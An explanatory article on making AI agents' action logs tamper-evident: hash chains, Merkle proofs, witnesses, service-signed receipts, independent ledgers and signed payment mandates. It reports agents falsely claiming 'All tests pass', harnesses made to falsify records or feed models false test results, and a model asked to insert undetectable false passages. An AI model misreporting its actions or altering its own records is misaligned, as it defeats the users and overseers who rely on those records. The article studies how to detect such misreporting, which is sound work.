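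A user who holds the transcript file can read it without waiting for an export, search it with any text editor and keep it after she closes her account. A developer who doubts the report "All tests pass" can look in the transcript for a command that ran the tests. She can also save a hash of the file, or a copy on a separate drive, to detect later changes to the original.

But the harness still writes the file, and even an accurate transcript would lack some events. Suppose the agent writes and runs a small program that connects to her bank. The transcript would contain the program's text and the command that started it, but it might have no entry for the connection. To find it, she would have to read the code and work out what it did, or consult a record made by her network or the bank.

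The file is also easy to change. An agent that runs commands under her account can often edit any file she can, including its own transcript, unless a sandbox (a confined environment for running programs) or a permission setting prevents it. She can also edit the transcript herself, which doesn't matter while she is only checking the agent's work for herself. But if she uses the file in a dispute with a client or with Anthropic, they have no reason to accept that it is unaltered.

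Fewer people may have such a file in future, because products for non-programmers are moving to the providers' servers. Anthropic's help page mentions Cowork tasks that consumers started on their own computers before October 6, 2026, while newer sessions run in Anthropic's cloud. Work can still run on the user's computer in OpenAI's desktop app, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says that messages and task context may go to the cloud even then. The user might then have one copy on her own disk and another with OpenAI. If the two differed, she would still need a way to tell which had changed.

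## How a record is made so that later changes show

A saved hash can reveal later changes to a fixed piece of text, but an agent's log grows with every step. Secure logging systems therefore compute a new hash after each entry, using both the entry and the previous hash.

### Chaining the four entries

The formula for a hash chain is:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain also needs an agreed starting value, h_0, such as a row of zeros. The log of the cancelled gym membership gives four hashes:

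```
h1 = H(h0 ‖ "Search the mailbox")
h2 = H(h1 ‖ "Open the gym's web page")
h3 = H(h2 ‖ "Draft the email")
h4 = H(h3 ‖ "Send the email")
```

Each hash goes into the next one, so h4 depends on all four entries.

Suppose the third entry includes the text of the draft. The woman wanted her membership to end in March, but the agent wrote "April", and someone at the provider later changes the entry to "March" to hide the mistake. Anyone who recomputes the chain will get the stored h1 and h2 but a different h3. If that person also replaces the stored h3, the mismatch moves to h4, because the stored h4 depends on the old h3.

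But the editor can also replace h4, which makes the chain consistent again. A program could do this almost instantly, and nothing in the chain would reveal the edit. The edit can be detected only if someone outside the provider's control has kept the original h4. A hash saved in this way is a *checkpoint*. Written out, h4 is only 64 characters long, so the woman could save it in a note or email it to a friend.

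A checkpoint can show that the log has changed, but it can't restore the original text. It also covers only what was in the log when she saved it, so it can't reveal an edit made before then. She also needs the checkpoint to detect a shortened log, because if the provider deletes the fourth entry and h4, the other three entries still form a valid chain.

### Secret codes and signatures

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) uses a hash chain to protect logs on computers that an intruder might take over. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The computer calculates a message authentication code from each chain value and a secret key, and stores the code next to that value. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old key.

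Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after the fourth entry can't recover the key needed to make a valid code for an altered third entry. A trusted computer elsewhere keeps the first key, uses it to derive the later ones and checks the codes.

Schneier and Kelsey stress that no method can protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the computer writes. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. Preventing one requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

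A user who doubts her provider has a different problem, because the provider has run the log from the start and would have had the first key. Message authentication codes, such as HMAC, don't help her much, because the same secret key both makes and checks the code. If the provider keeps the key, she has to ask the provider whether the code is right. If the provider gives her the key, she can check the code herself, but she could also make a valid code for a log she invented, so the gym or a court would have no reason to accept her log.

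A digital signature avoids this because the woman can verify it with the provider's public key but can't forge it. If the provider signed the version with "April" and later shows one with "March", her signed copy is evidence against the provider.

HMACs are still useful for catching tool results that a model makes up. Figuera discusses a proposal by Abhinaba Basu in which the software running an agent issues receipts with HMACs. A model without access to the key can't produce a valid code for a made-up result. But Figuera's objection to ordinary agent logs also applies to these receipts, because the operator's own software makes them.

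### From a chain to a tree

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that a log contains a particular entry, because the checker has to work through every later entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that a log of 80 million events contains one randomly chosen event. Their prototype used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, and needed 3 KB.

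For the gym log, the tree looks like this:

```
              r
           /     \
         p         q
        / \       / \
       a   b     c   d
       |   |     |   |
      e1  e2    e3  e4
```

Suppose a log has four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. Hashing a and b together gives p, and hashing c and d together gives q. Hashing p and q together gives r, the *root*, which serves as the checkpoint for the whole log. Any change to the third entry changes c, then q, then r.

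*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a tree of this kind for public logs of website certificates. Software that follows it puts a 0 byte before an entry and a 1 byte before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose the woman has the root r and wants to prove that the log contains "Send the email". The provider gives her two hashes, c and p. She then does three calculations:

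1. She hashes the entry to get d.
2. She hashes c and d together to get q.
3. She hashes p and q together and compares the result with r.

If they match, the entry was in the log when the provider computed that root. She could give the gym the same proof without revealing her mailbox search.

A proof for a log of n entries contains at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so each doubling of the log adds only one hash. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long.

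| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the agent pauses for approval before it sends the email, and the woman saves the root at that point. The log has three entries, so its root is H(p ‖ c). After the agent sends the email, the provider shows her the new root, r, and gives her c, d and p. She makes two checks:

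- H(p ‖ c) must equal the root she saved.
- H(p ‖ H(c ‖ d)) must equal the new root.

If the provider had changed the third entry in the meantime, the old root would match only the original c and the new root only a different one, so no single value of c would pass both checks. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach designed these proofs for a log whose keeper is "totally untrusted". They point out that the proofs only work if someone asks for them. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a new entry, it can alter the entry without anyone noticing.

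### Different logs for different people

A dishonest provider can also keep two logs and show them to different people, which is called a *split view*. Suppose the agent did open the bank's web page, and the bank is now investigating a strange login. The provider shows the woman the familiar four entries but shows the bank five, the third being the visit to its page. The provider has signed both roots. Every proof that the woman or the bank requests will work, because each proof refers to a tree that exists.

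To expose it, the woman and the bank have to compare roots. They can then ask the provider for a consistency proof between the two trees, which it can't produce. The two signed roots would be evidence of misconduct that anyone could check.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, has the same weakness. A certificate states that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site, so a false one could help an impostor pose as the gym. The gym can search the logs for certificates it never requested. But Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log could show different people inconsistent versions. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedy to other work.

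Crosby and Wallach proposed that everyone who adds an entry should immediately send the signed root to auditors, who would compare the roots they receive. They assumed that at least one auditor would be incorruptible. Few ordinary users would do this by hand, but software can do much of it for them.

In newer designs, an independent server called a *witness* stores the latest root it has seen from each log. When the log grows, its operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its signature and the time. The user's software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Figuera traces this idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues, and uses a log with witnesses to publish signed receipts for agents' actions.

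Suppose there are three witnesses and the woman's software requires signatures from two of them. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so the provider could get both of its logs accepted only if a shared witness signed two contradictory roots, which an honest witness won't do. More generally, if the software requires k signatures from n witnesses, any two groups of signers share at least 2k − n members. One dishonest witness could defeat a two-of-three rule but not a three-of-four rule, where any two groups share at least two witnesses.

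A witness's signature means only that the log has grown without contradicting the roots that witness saw earlier. The witness does not read the entries, and its first signature on a log is weak evidence because it has no earlier root to compare against.

An agent's log is also private, unlike a list of certificates, and usually only the user could recognize a wrong entry. A provider could partly solve this by putting the final hash of every user's session into one large tree and asking witnesses to sign only its root. If the tree covered a million sessions, the woman would need a 640-byte proof that hers was among them. Each session would also need one fixed place in the tree. Otherwise the provider could include two versions of her session and show each to a different person.

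### A proposed log format for agents

Most developer tools had not adopted these methods by mid-2026. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tools that record agents' runs, including LangSmith and Langfuse, and found that none made its stored records tamper-evident.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format in which every record contains the hash of the record before it. Each record also includes the time, the agent, the type of action and its outcome. In the March version, the software writes the previous record in a standard form before applying SHA-256, because even an extra space would change the hash.

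Sharif uses separate records for each tool call and each response, and adds one at the start of the session and one at the end. If every call got a response, the four entries of the gym log would become ten records. The closing record contains a session hash, which depends on the whole chain. Sharif recommends but does not require storing this hash in a separate append-only system, where it can serve as a checkpoint. Signatures are also optional, so the holder of a log that conforms to the March version could still rebuild the chain unnoticed.

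The records contain hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs in place of the text. This protects privacy but makes the log less useful to someone who has nothing else to check it against. The woman would learn that the agent called a "send" tool, but she would need her own copy of the email to see what it sent. She could then hash the tool's inputs and compare the result with the log.

When the law requires a record to be deleted, a marker replaces it and keeps the old record's hash so that readers can still check the chain. A reader can see that a record was deleted, but can't tell from the marker whether the stated reason was the real one.

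The August version also requires the software to mark each record as written before, during or after the action. If the system refuses an action, it must record the decision before the action could have run, because a record written later is no evidence that the check stopped anything. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the software must also write a record before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. The August version also allows timestamps from an independent authority, which make it harder to backdate a record.

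The Agent Audit Trail is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft is not itself a standard. It expires within six months unless someone renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as "work in progress".

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is another of several such proposals. The IETF lists both it and the March version of Sharif's draft as individual submissions. Even the published specification for version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency has only "Experimental" status.

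### A log on the user's own computer

Zhang has built a working version of the "Right to History" for agents that run on a person's own machine. The program, PunkGo, sits between the agent and the log. Only PunkGo can add entries, and it treats the agent as untrusted. Zhang calls it a kernel, although it runs as an ordinary process and not as the core of the operating system.

The agent submits each action to the kernel, which checks whether the agent has permission and enough budget left. The kernel then adds an entry to the log, updates a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's position and hash. The user can also set rules that hold certain actions until she approves them, and the log records both the request and her answer.

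Zhang argues that the design guarantees five things:

- The log only grows.
- Every action that passes the permission and budget checks gets an entry.
- The root always matches the contents of the log.
- The kernel never accepts an action outside an agent's permissions.
- No agent spends more than its budget.

Zhang gives only proof sketches for these guarantees, and no computer has checked them, but Zhang also tested each guarantee. In one test, Zhang recorded five actions and then edited the third directly in the database, bypassing the kernel. The edited entry no longer matched its hash in the tree, and its inclusion proof failed.

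Recording an action adds little delay. On a desktop PC, it took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the type of action, and the kernel could handle about 400 actions a second. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's median coding session had 59 actions, so recording a session of that length would add less than a tenth of a second. With 10,000 entries, the software took about 19 milliseconds to produce an inclusion proof because it inefficiently loads every stored hash first, which made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

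The guarantee of completeness is limited because the agent, not the kernel, runs each command and reports the result. The kernel checks only the format of the report. It also doesn't confine the agent, so unless something else does, a command that the agent never reports will leave no entry.

Refused actions leave no entry either. In another of Zhang's tests, an agent submitted 20 actions. The kernel blocked the five that were outside the agent's permissions and recorded the other 15. If an agent tried to open a folder of bank statements and the kernel refused, the owner would find no sign of the attempt in the log. Zhang defends this as a deliberate trade-off and says the kernel could be set up to log refusals, but it's a poor default for someone who wants to know what the agent tried to do.

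PunkGo also does not protect the log from anyone with full control of the computer. That person could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the tree. At home, that person is usually the user, so the gym would have no reason to trust the log unless someone else had kept an earlier root. Zhang's software can export signed roots, but the user still has to give them to an outside party.

### Proving what a chatbot said

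The same methods apply to a conversation. Allan Brooks, for example, might want to prove that ChatGPT told him it would escalate his conversation to OpenAI. A screenshot is weak evidence of this, because anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change the words on a web page, keeping the real logo and layout, and then take a screenshot. If Brooks had given someone else a hash of the screenshot, he could show that it hadn't changed since then, but not that it was genuine when he took it.

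The encrypted connection between his browser and OpenAI doesn't give him proof either. The browser checks that it has reached the right server when it connects, and then both sides protect the text with shared secret keys. As with an HMAC, either side could have produced any message in a recording of the connection, so the recording would not convince an outsider.

A share link, which opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's website, is stronger evidence. The reader's browser fetches the page, so the reader knows the text comes from the provider and not from the user's image editor. This may be enough in a dispute with the gym, where the provider has little reason to lie. But the link shows only what the provider's server delivers today. The user or the provider can take the page down, and the provider could alter it. The page may also leave out personal settings or stored memories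 that shaped the answer.

If the provider signed transcripts, users could keep the proof themselves. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a format for signed transcripts that covers messages, tool calls, results and reasoning. A transcript signed by OpenAI would still be good evidence if the company later deleted its copy, because Brooks couldn't have forged it and OpenAI would find it hard to disown.

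The provider could also arrange the messages in a Merkle tree and sign the root. A user could then show one message, with its inclusion proof, and keep the rest private. Someone could guess a short hidden message such as "yes" by hashing likely candidates, so the software would have to add a random value to each message before hashing it. A single message can also mislead readers, because the user may have earlier asked the chatbot to play a role.

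A notarized web session could provide evidence even if the provider refused to sign anything. In systems such as TLSNotary, an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection, so the user's browser never has the complete key and can't forge the server's replies. The notary signs a commitment to the data received, without having to read it, and the user can later reveal selected parts. An outsider has to trust that the notary and the user didn't collude. If the user reopens an old chat to notarize it, the record proves only what the server sent on the day it was reopened.

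### False and missing entries

A signed transcript would prove that ChatGPT told Brooks his conversation was "marked for human review", but not that anyone at OpenAI had marked it. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, and the tree would preserve it like any other entry. In one experiment, false records passed their hash check.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's own system, NovaFabric, combines signatures, independent timestamps and a Merkle log. He warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried. Yet across ten test scenarios, its records contained on average only about 65% of the kinds of evidence they should have, because the software did not yet capture some types of event.

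## Records written by someone other than the AI's operator

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, as Dai and colleagues showed with aider, an open-source harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's record and made aider falsify the record while it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

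An entry's credibility depends on who wrote it. Suppose the harness recorded "Send the email" for a message that was never sent. The woman in the gym membership case could discover this from her mail company's log, unless that log had the same false entry. Two separate companies are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, and they would have to cooperate to tell the same lie. Two records from one company don't give her this protection, even if both are signed many times.

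Proposals for better records differ mainly in how independent the record's writer is from the agent's operator, the party that runs the harness. In a consumer product, the operator is normally the provider.

### Receipts signed by the harness

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that uses the harness's record to check the model's statements. The harness remains the only writer. After each tool call, it creates a receipt with these fields:

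- a receipt number
- the tool's name
- hashes of the inputs and the raw output
- the number of results
- facts taken from the output, such as senders' names or prices
- the time and duration of the call
- an HMAC made with a secret key that the model cannot read

The model receives the tool's output and the receipt number. It is instructed to tag each factual claim in its answer with the supporting receipt and to mark whether the claim repeats the output or is an inference. Other software compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user a rating, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

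Suppose the agent searches the woman's mailbox and finds three emails from the gym. If the model reports that there were none, the software flags the statement because the receipt shows a count of three. It also flags "I sent the cancellation" if there is no receipt for a "send" call.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Basu inserted a false statement into an otherwise correct answer in 1,200 of them and left the other 600 unaltered.

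| Type of false statement | Example in the gym case | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | "I sent the cancellation", with no "send" call | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | "There are no emails from the gym" | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | "The last email came from the gym's owner", when a trainer sent it | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | "The gym sent you five emails", when it sent three | 87.6% |
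| An inference presented as a fact | "The gym is unhappy that you're leaving" | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | A link to a cancellation policy it had not read | 78.4% |

The checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each answer and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. For comparison, asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the false statements and took three to five seconds. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91% for NabaOS, but it should be about 87%, the average of the rates by type, because each type had 200 cases.

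Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding agent wrongly reported "All tests pass", each of its text searches would have produced a valid receipt, and NabaOS would have had to detect that a text search is not a test. NabaOS also depends on the model to tag its answers. Between 85% and 92% of answers included the tags, depending on the model, and NabaOS treats an untagged answer as having no evidence behind it.

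NabaOS cannot catch a dishonest or faulty operator, because the operator's software writes the receipts. If the mail tool crashes and a bug in the harness records the result as "sent", the model's statement matches the receipt, and the woman sees "Fully Verified" next to an email that doesn't exist. The operator could also leave out a receipt.

The receipt format has a smaller flaw that would be easy to fix. As Basu prints it, the HMAC doesn't cover the number of results or the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate it. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count from three to zero, and the HMAC would still match.

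Other designs separate the recorder from the agent but leave it under the operator's control. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes recorders that receive events from the harness, read its transcript, or sit between the harness, the model and the tools. The agent's tools cannot access the log or the signing key, so the agent can't rewrite its own record. But each recorder "sees only the calls that reach it", and the operator decides where to put it.

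Halo-record, an open-source logging package for companies that sell agents, has the same limit. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that the package's author, Brian Kuan, wants an outside party to store checkpoints of its hash chain. Those checkpoints would expose a later deletion, but not an action that the package never recorded.

### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept only their own append-only log, and the other thirteen did not keep even that.

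A language model made these judgments from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the sixteenth. The audit did not cover Claude Code because its source code is not public.

The researchers also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Of the records from 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 lacked tool calls the model had made, because of this or one other kind of rejection. The records looked complete, and those affected only by the first kind contained nothing false, but a reader could not have learned from them that the agent had attempted the missing calls.

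Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record to compare it with. In one study, researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one passage in each copy. They designed the changes to be hard to spot. The model that best distinguished the copies from the originals detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals as altered. Another model detected 85%, but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. A panel of twenty people detected 37% by majority vote. The models could still use the records to identify the fault behind a task in 74% to 91% of runs.

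Dai and colleagues base their proposed remedy on the fact that every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings. A separate process, the logger, keeps a ledger of all messages between the harness and the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. The harness cannot write to the ledger and can reach the model only through the logger.

Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. If a message is only in the ledger, the harness left it out, and if a message is only in the record, the harness invented it or changed a real one. The software ignores some text that a harness is allowed to write itself, such as an error message to the model.

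| Test | False or altered records found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered records from runs with DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exceptions chosen beforehand |
| Altered records from runs with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| A harness gives the model false test results | 11 of 11 | 0 of 14 |

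The GPT-5.5 result is the most convincing, because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The software missed one rewritten passage and one omission. It also reported omissions in some of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. In the DeepSeek test, the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading the records, so that test's low rate of false alarms is less reliable.

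They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false passages that the software would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same record. A one-line fix that made the rule stricter stopped every attempt in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

A log of messages alone would not catch a harness that also gives the model false information. In the last test in the table, the harness changed failing test results to passing ones before the model received them, so the log of messages contained the false results too. The ledger exposed this because it also contained each test program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. In the gym case, if the harness returned "sent" to the model after the mail tool had failed,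 the logged messages would match the model's report, and only a record from the tool or the mail company could reveal the failure.

The ledger was tested on only fourteen coding tasks, with the five harnesses working for at most seven minutes per run. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger records only its exit code, not its text. The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest.

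The model provider's stored copies offer some protection against a dishonest operator. The software produced the same findings from the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs as it did from the ledger. Users of ChatGPT or Claude Cowork don't have this protection, because the provider is also the operator and they can't place a logger between the provider's harness and its model.

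*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a second writer of records for tasks such as sending email or logging in to an account. A separate program must sign every call that uses the agent's credentials, so it can record those calls without monitoring the whole computer. Unlike Zhang's PunkGo, it also records the calls it refuses. If the agent tried to use one of those credentials at the woman's bank, she would find an entry even if the program had blocked the attempt.

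The program also includes the latest hash of its record in each call, which gives every service a checkpoint. An administrator can switch the program off, but doing so stops a regular signed signal and leaves a visible gap. The program doesn't detect actions that need no credentials, such as editing a file. The harness can report these actions, and the record labels those reports as coming from the harness.

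### Receipts signed by the service

In Figuera's system, Sello, the services an agent contacts sign receipts for its calls, much as passing iPhones report the position of a lost AirTag in Apple's Find My network. The AirTag has no internet connection, so the iPhones send its position in encrypted messages that only its owner can read.

To use it, the woman needs a pair of encryption keys. Her public key goes into an authorization token, a signed digital pass that the agent presents to each service. The agent can't substitute another key, because that would break the signature on the token. In the gym case, the service that receives the agent's call is her mail company:

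1. The agent asks the mail company to send the cancellation and presents the token.
2. The mail company checks the token and sends the email, or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, hashes of the request and the response, and the result: success, error or denied.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the woman's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own secret key.
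5. It publishes the signed receipt in a public Merkle log with independent witnesses.
6. The woman's software computes a hash of the token and searches the log for receipts labeled with it.
7. It checks the inclusion proof and the mail company's signature, then decrypts the receipt with her secret key.

She can compare the receipt with her own copy of the request. If the provider changed "April" to "March" in its log to hide the agent's mistake, the hash in the receipt would still match only the request with "April". Neither the agent nor the provider could forge a receipt without the mail company's key.

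Receipts require little computation. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service needed about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner's software needed about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. A receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte, whatever the size of the email. The timings exclude sending the receipt to a public log, which the service can do after it has answered the agent.

By signing the receipt, the mail company commits to the record's accuracy, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), but it can commit only to what it observed. The gym gets an ordinary email with no token attached, so under Sello it receives no call that it could sign a receipt for. If the gym let agents cancel memberships through its own service, it could sign a receipt for the cancellation itself, which would be much better evidence.

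Figuera also acknowledges that if an agent makes no call to a participating service, there is no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or active elsewhere. An agent that logged in to the bank through the woman's own browser, without presenting a token, would leave nothing in the Sello log. Zhao describes a case in which an independent mail gateway reveals a fourth email missing from an agent's log, but only because every email has to pass through the gateway.

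A service could also conspire with the operator and sign a false receipt. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a task often involves more than one. This helps less if one company runs the agent, the mailbox and the calendar.

The log could return only some of the receipts for a token. If it held twenty and returned ten, each of the ten would still pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log and search it herself, or services could publish to several logs. The public part of each receipt also shows which service signed it and includes a label that links it to other receipts for the same token. If the owner loses her secret key, she can never read her old receipts again.

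### Why a service would take part

Figuera reported that no services were issuing Sello receipts in 2026 and saw no reason for them to start. A service would have to pay for the software, and the receipts would create evidence that a customer might use against it. For example, a gym that profits when members struggle to cancel has little reason to sign proof that a member asked to cancel.

Kuan told Zorz that companies selling agents adopt his logging package "because it closes deals", since business customers ask before they buy what an agent did with their data. He described most early users, though, as engineers and security researchers trying it out. An individual consumer has no similar bargaining power over her bank or gym.

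Figuera suggests this might change if regulators required receipts in a particular format, if payment systems refused to pay services that don't issue them, or if customers preferred services that do and paid more for them. Figuera expects the last to take longer because people would first have to learn why receipts matter.

Until then, users have to rely on records that services already keep, such as a bank's login history. These records usually lack a signature that the user could show to others, but a user who is only checking an agent's work for herself has little need for one.

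### Signed purchases

Merchants and payment companies have a stronger reason to sign records, because one of them may have to bear the loss when a customer disputes a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for signing records of what an agent buys. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

Suppose the woman asks her agent to join a cheaper gym for no more than $30 a month. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the new gym signs a checkout that lists what she would buy and the price. A "Trusted Surface", a screen that no language model may control, then shows her the checkout and asks for her approval. Her approval produces two signed authorizations, called mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the gym, and the payment mandate to the companies that handle the payment. The gym and its payment processor each return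 a signed receipt.

If she doesn't want to approve the final purchase, she can approve limits in advance, such as the $30 maximum. The agent then signs the final mandates itself, and the gym and the payment companies check them against her limits.

She therefore sees the terms when she approves them, but AP2 does not guarantee that she can see the signed records later. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* promises users "transparent visibility over their agents' activities", but the specification doesn't name the user as a recipient of the receipts. They go to the shopping agent and, for payments, also to the company that supplies the payment credentials and possibly the card network. The specification also doesn't define how long anyone must keep the records or how a person would retrieve them in a dispute. An agent's provider could display the records in its app, but the specification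 doesn't require it to.

The other payment schemes are no clearer on this point. UCP (2026), the documentation for a checkout standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate's purpose as "protects business" and the payment mandate's as "protects funds". Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, which according to the FIDO Alliance combines the consumer's identity, instructions to the agent and resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Fourez (2026), writing for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as proof that "consumers, merchants, and issuers can rely on", but does not say where a cardholder could open it.

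EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments, is working on a framework that would let "payment participants" register and retrieve what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The article describes this as information for merchants, card issuers and networks.

The parties to an AP2 purchase may also be less independent than they seem. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the agent writes the contents of the payment mandate and the Trusted Surface displays them to the user. AP2 allows one company to provide both the agent and the Trusted Surface. The woman would then depend on that company to show her what she was signing, although the new gym, a separate party, would still sign the checkout.

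Even a complete set of signatures might not show that the agent bought the right thing. If the woman asked for a membership she could cancel every month and the agent chose a twelve-month contract, her limits would catch the mistake only if they included cancellation terms. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about signed carts in general, and adds that such schemes work only where merchants have adopted them.

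The researchers' tests suggest that evidence of a purchase's terms is scarce. In September 2026, they checked whether the websites of an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service gave an agent enough information to decide on a purchase. The resort's nightly rate, for example, included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether the room was affordable. They found no merchant-signed offer before purchase on any of the four sites. Where the terms were clear, the agent's own record of what it had seen was the only evidence of them at that stage. The researchers stopped before checkout, so a completed purchase might have produced better evidence, such as a confirmation from the merchant or a record from the payment processor.

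Payment records also cover only purchases. The woman's original request, to cancel her old membership by email, involved no payment, so none of these schemes would have produced a record of it.

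## How to show that an AI did not do something

Receipts, delivery logs and signed purchases record what happened, but the woman in the gym membership case also wants evidence of what the agent did not do. The agent reported "I did not open your bank account", and none of the four entries in its log involves a bank. Zhao identifies when records can support a claim like this, and proves that a log written only by the party being examined cannot.

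Suppose she banks with Harbor Bank (an invented name), and the claim is that the agent did not log in to her account there between 10:00 and 10:15 that morning.

### Three verdicts and two possible histories

Zhao's method gives one of three verdicts on a claim that all of an agent's actions obeyed a rule:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took an action that broke the rule.
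- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each one obeyed the rule.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The person checking the claim then names the record that is missing.

The proof uses a simplified model. The agent and the company that runs it write their own log and may sign it. They may leave out actions but never record one that did not happen. An independent writer, such as the bank, accurately records whatever passes through its systems, and neither the agent nor the company can alter or forge those records. A method of reaching verdicts is *sound* if it never returns a wrong "supported" or "contradicted" in any history that fits these assumptions.

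Now compare two histories of the same morning:

| | The agent never logged in to the bank | The agent logged in at 10:07 and the harness left it out |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | True | False |
| The harness's log | Four entries | The same four entries |
| The bank's login history | No login | A login at 10:07 |

The harness's log contains the same four entries whether or not the agent logged in, so someone who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent had logged in, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it hadn't, so a sound method has to return "undecidable". The same argument applies to a log of any length, as long as the agent's side could have hidden a login without changing the independent records.

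Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the harness would sign the same four entries in both histories. A checkpoint saved by a friend would also match in both. The bank's login history differs, which is why Zhao requires a record that the agent's side does not write. Dai and colleagues' ledger exposed aider's false records because it, too, was kept outside the harness.

The model assumes that a harness never invents entries and a bank never loses any, but both can happen in practice. The impossibility result does not depend on the first assumption, because invented entries would let even more histories fit the same log and make a verdict of "supported" no easier to justify. An inaccurate bank would be a more serious problem, because the verdict would rest on a faulty record. Zhao also proves only what is necessary for support, and did not test the method on a running agent.

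Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. A single login that the records tie to the agent is enough, even if every other log has disappeared. But if the woman uses the same account, an entry at 10:07 might be hers. If her instruction had been "don't log in without my approval", showing that the agent broke it would also require a complete record of her approvals, to establish that she had not approved that login.

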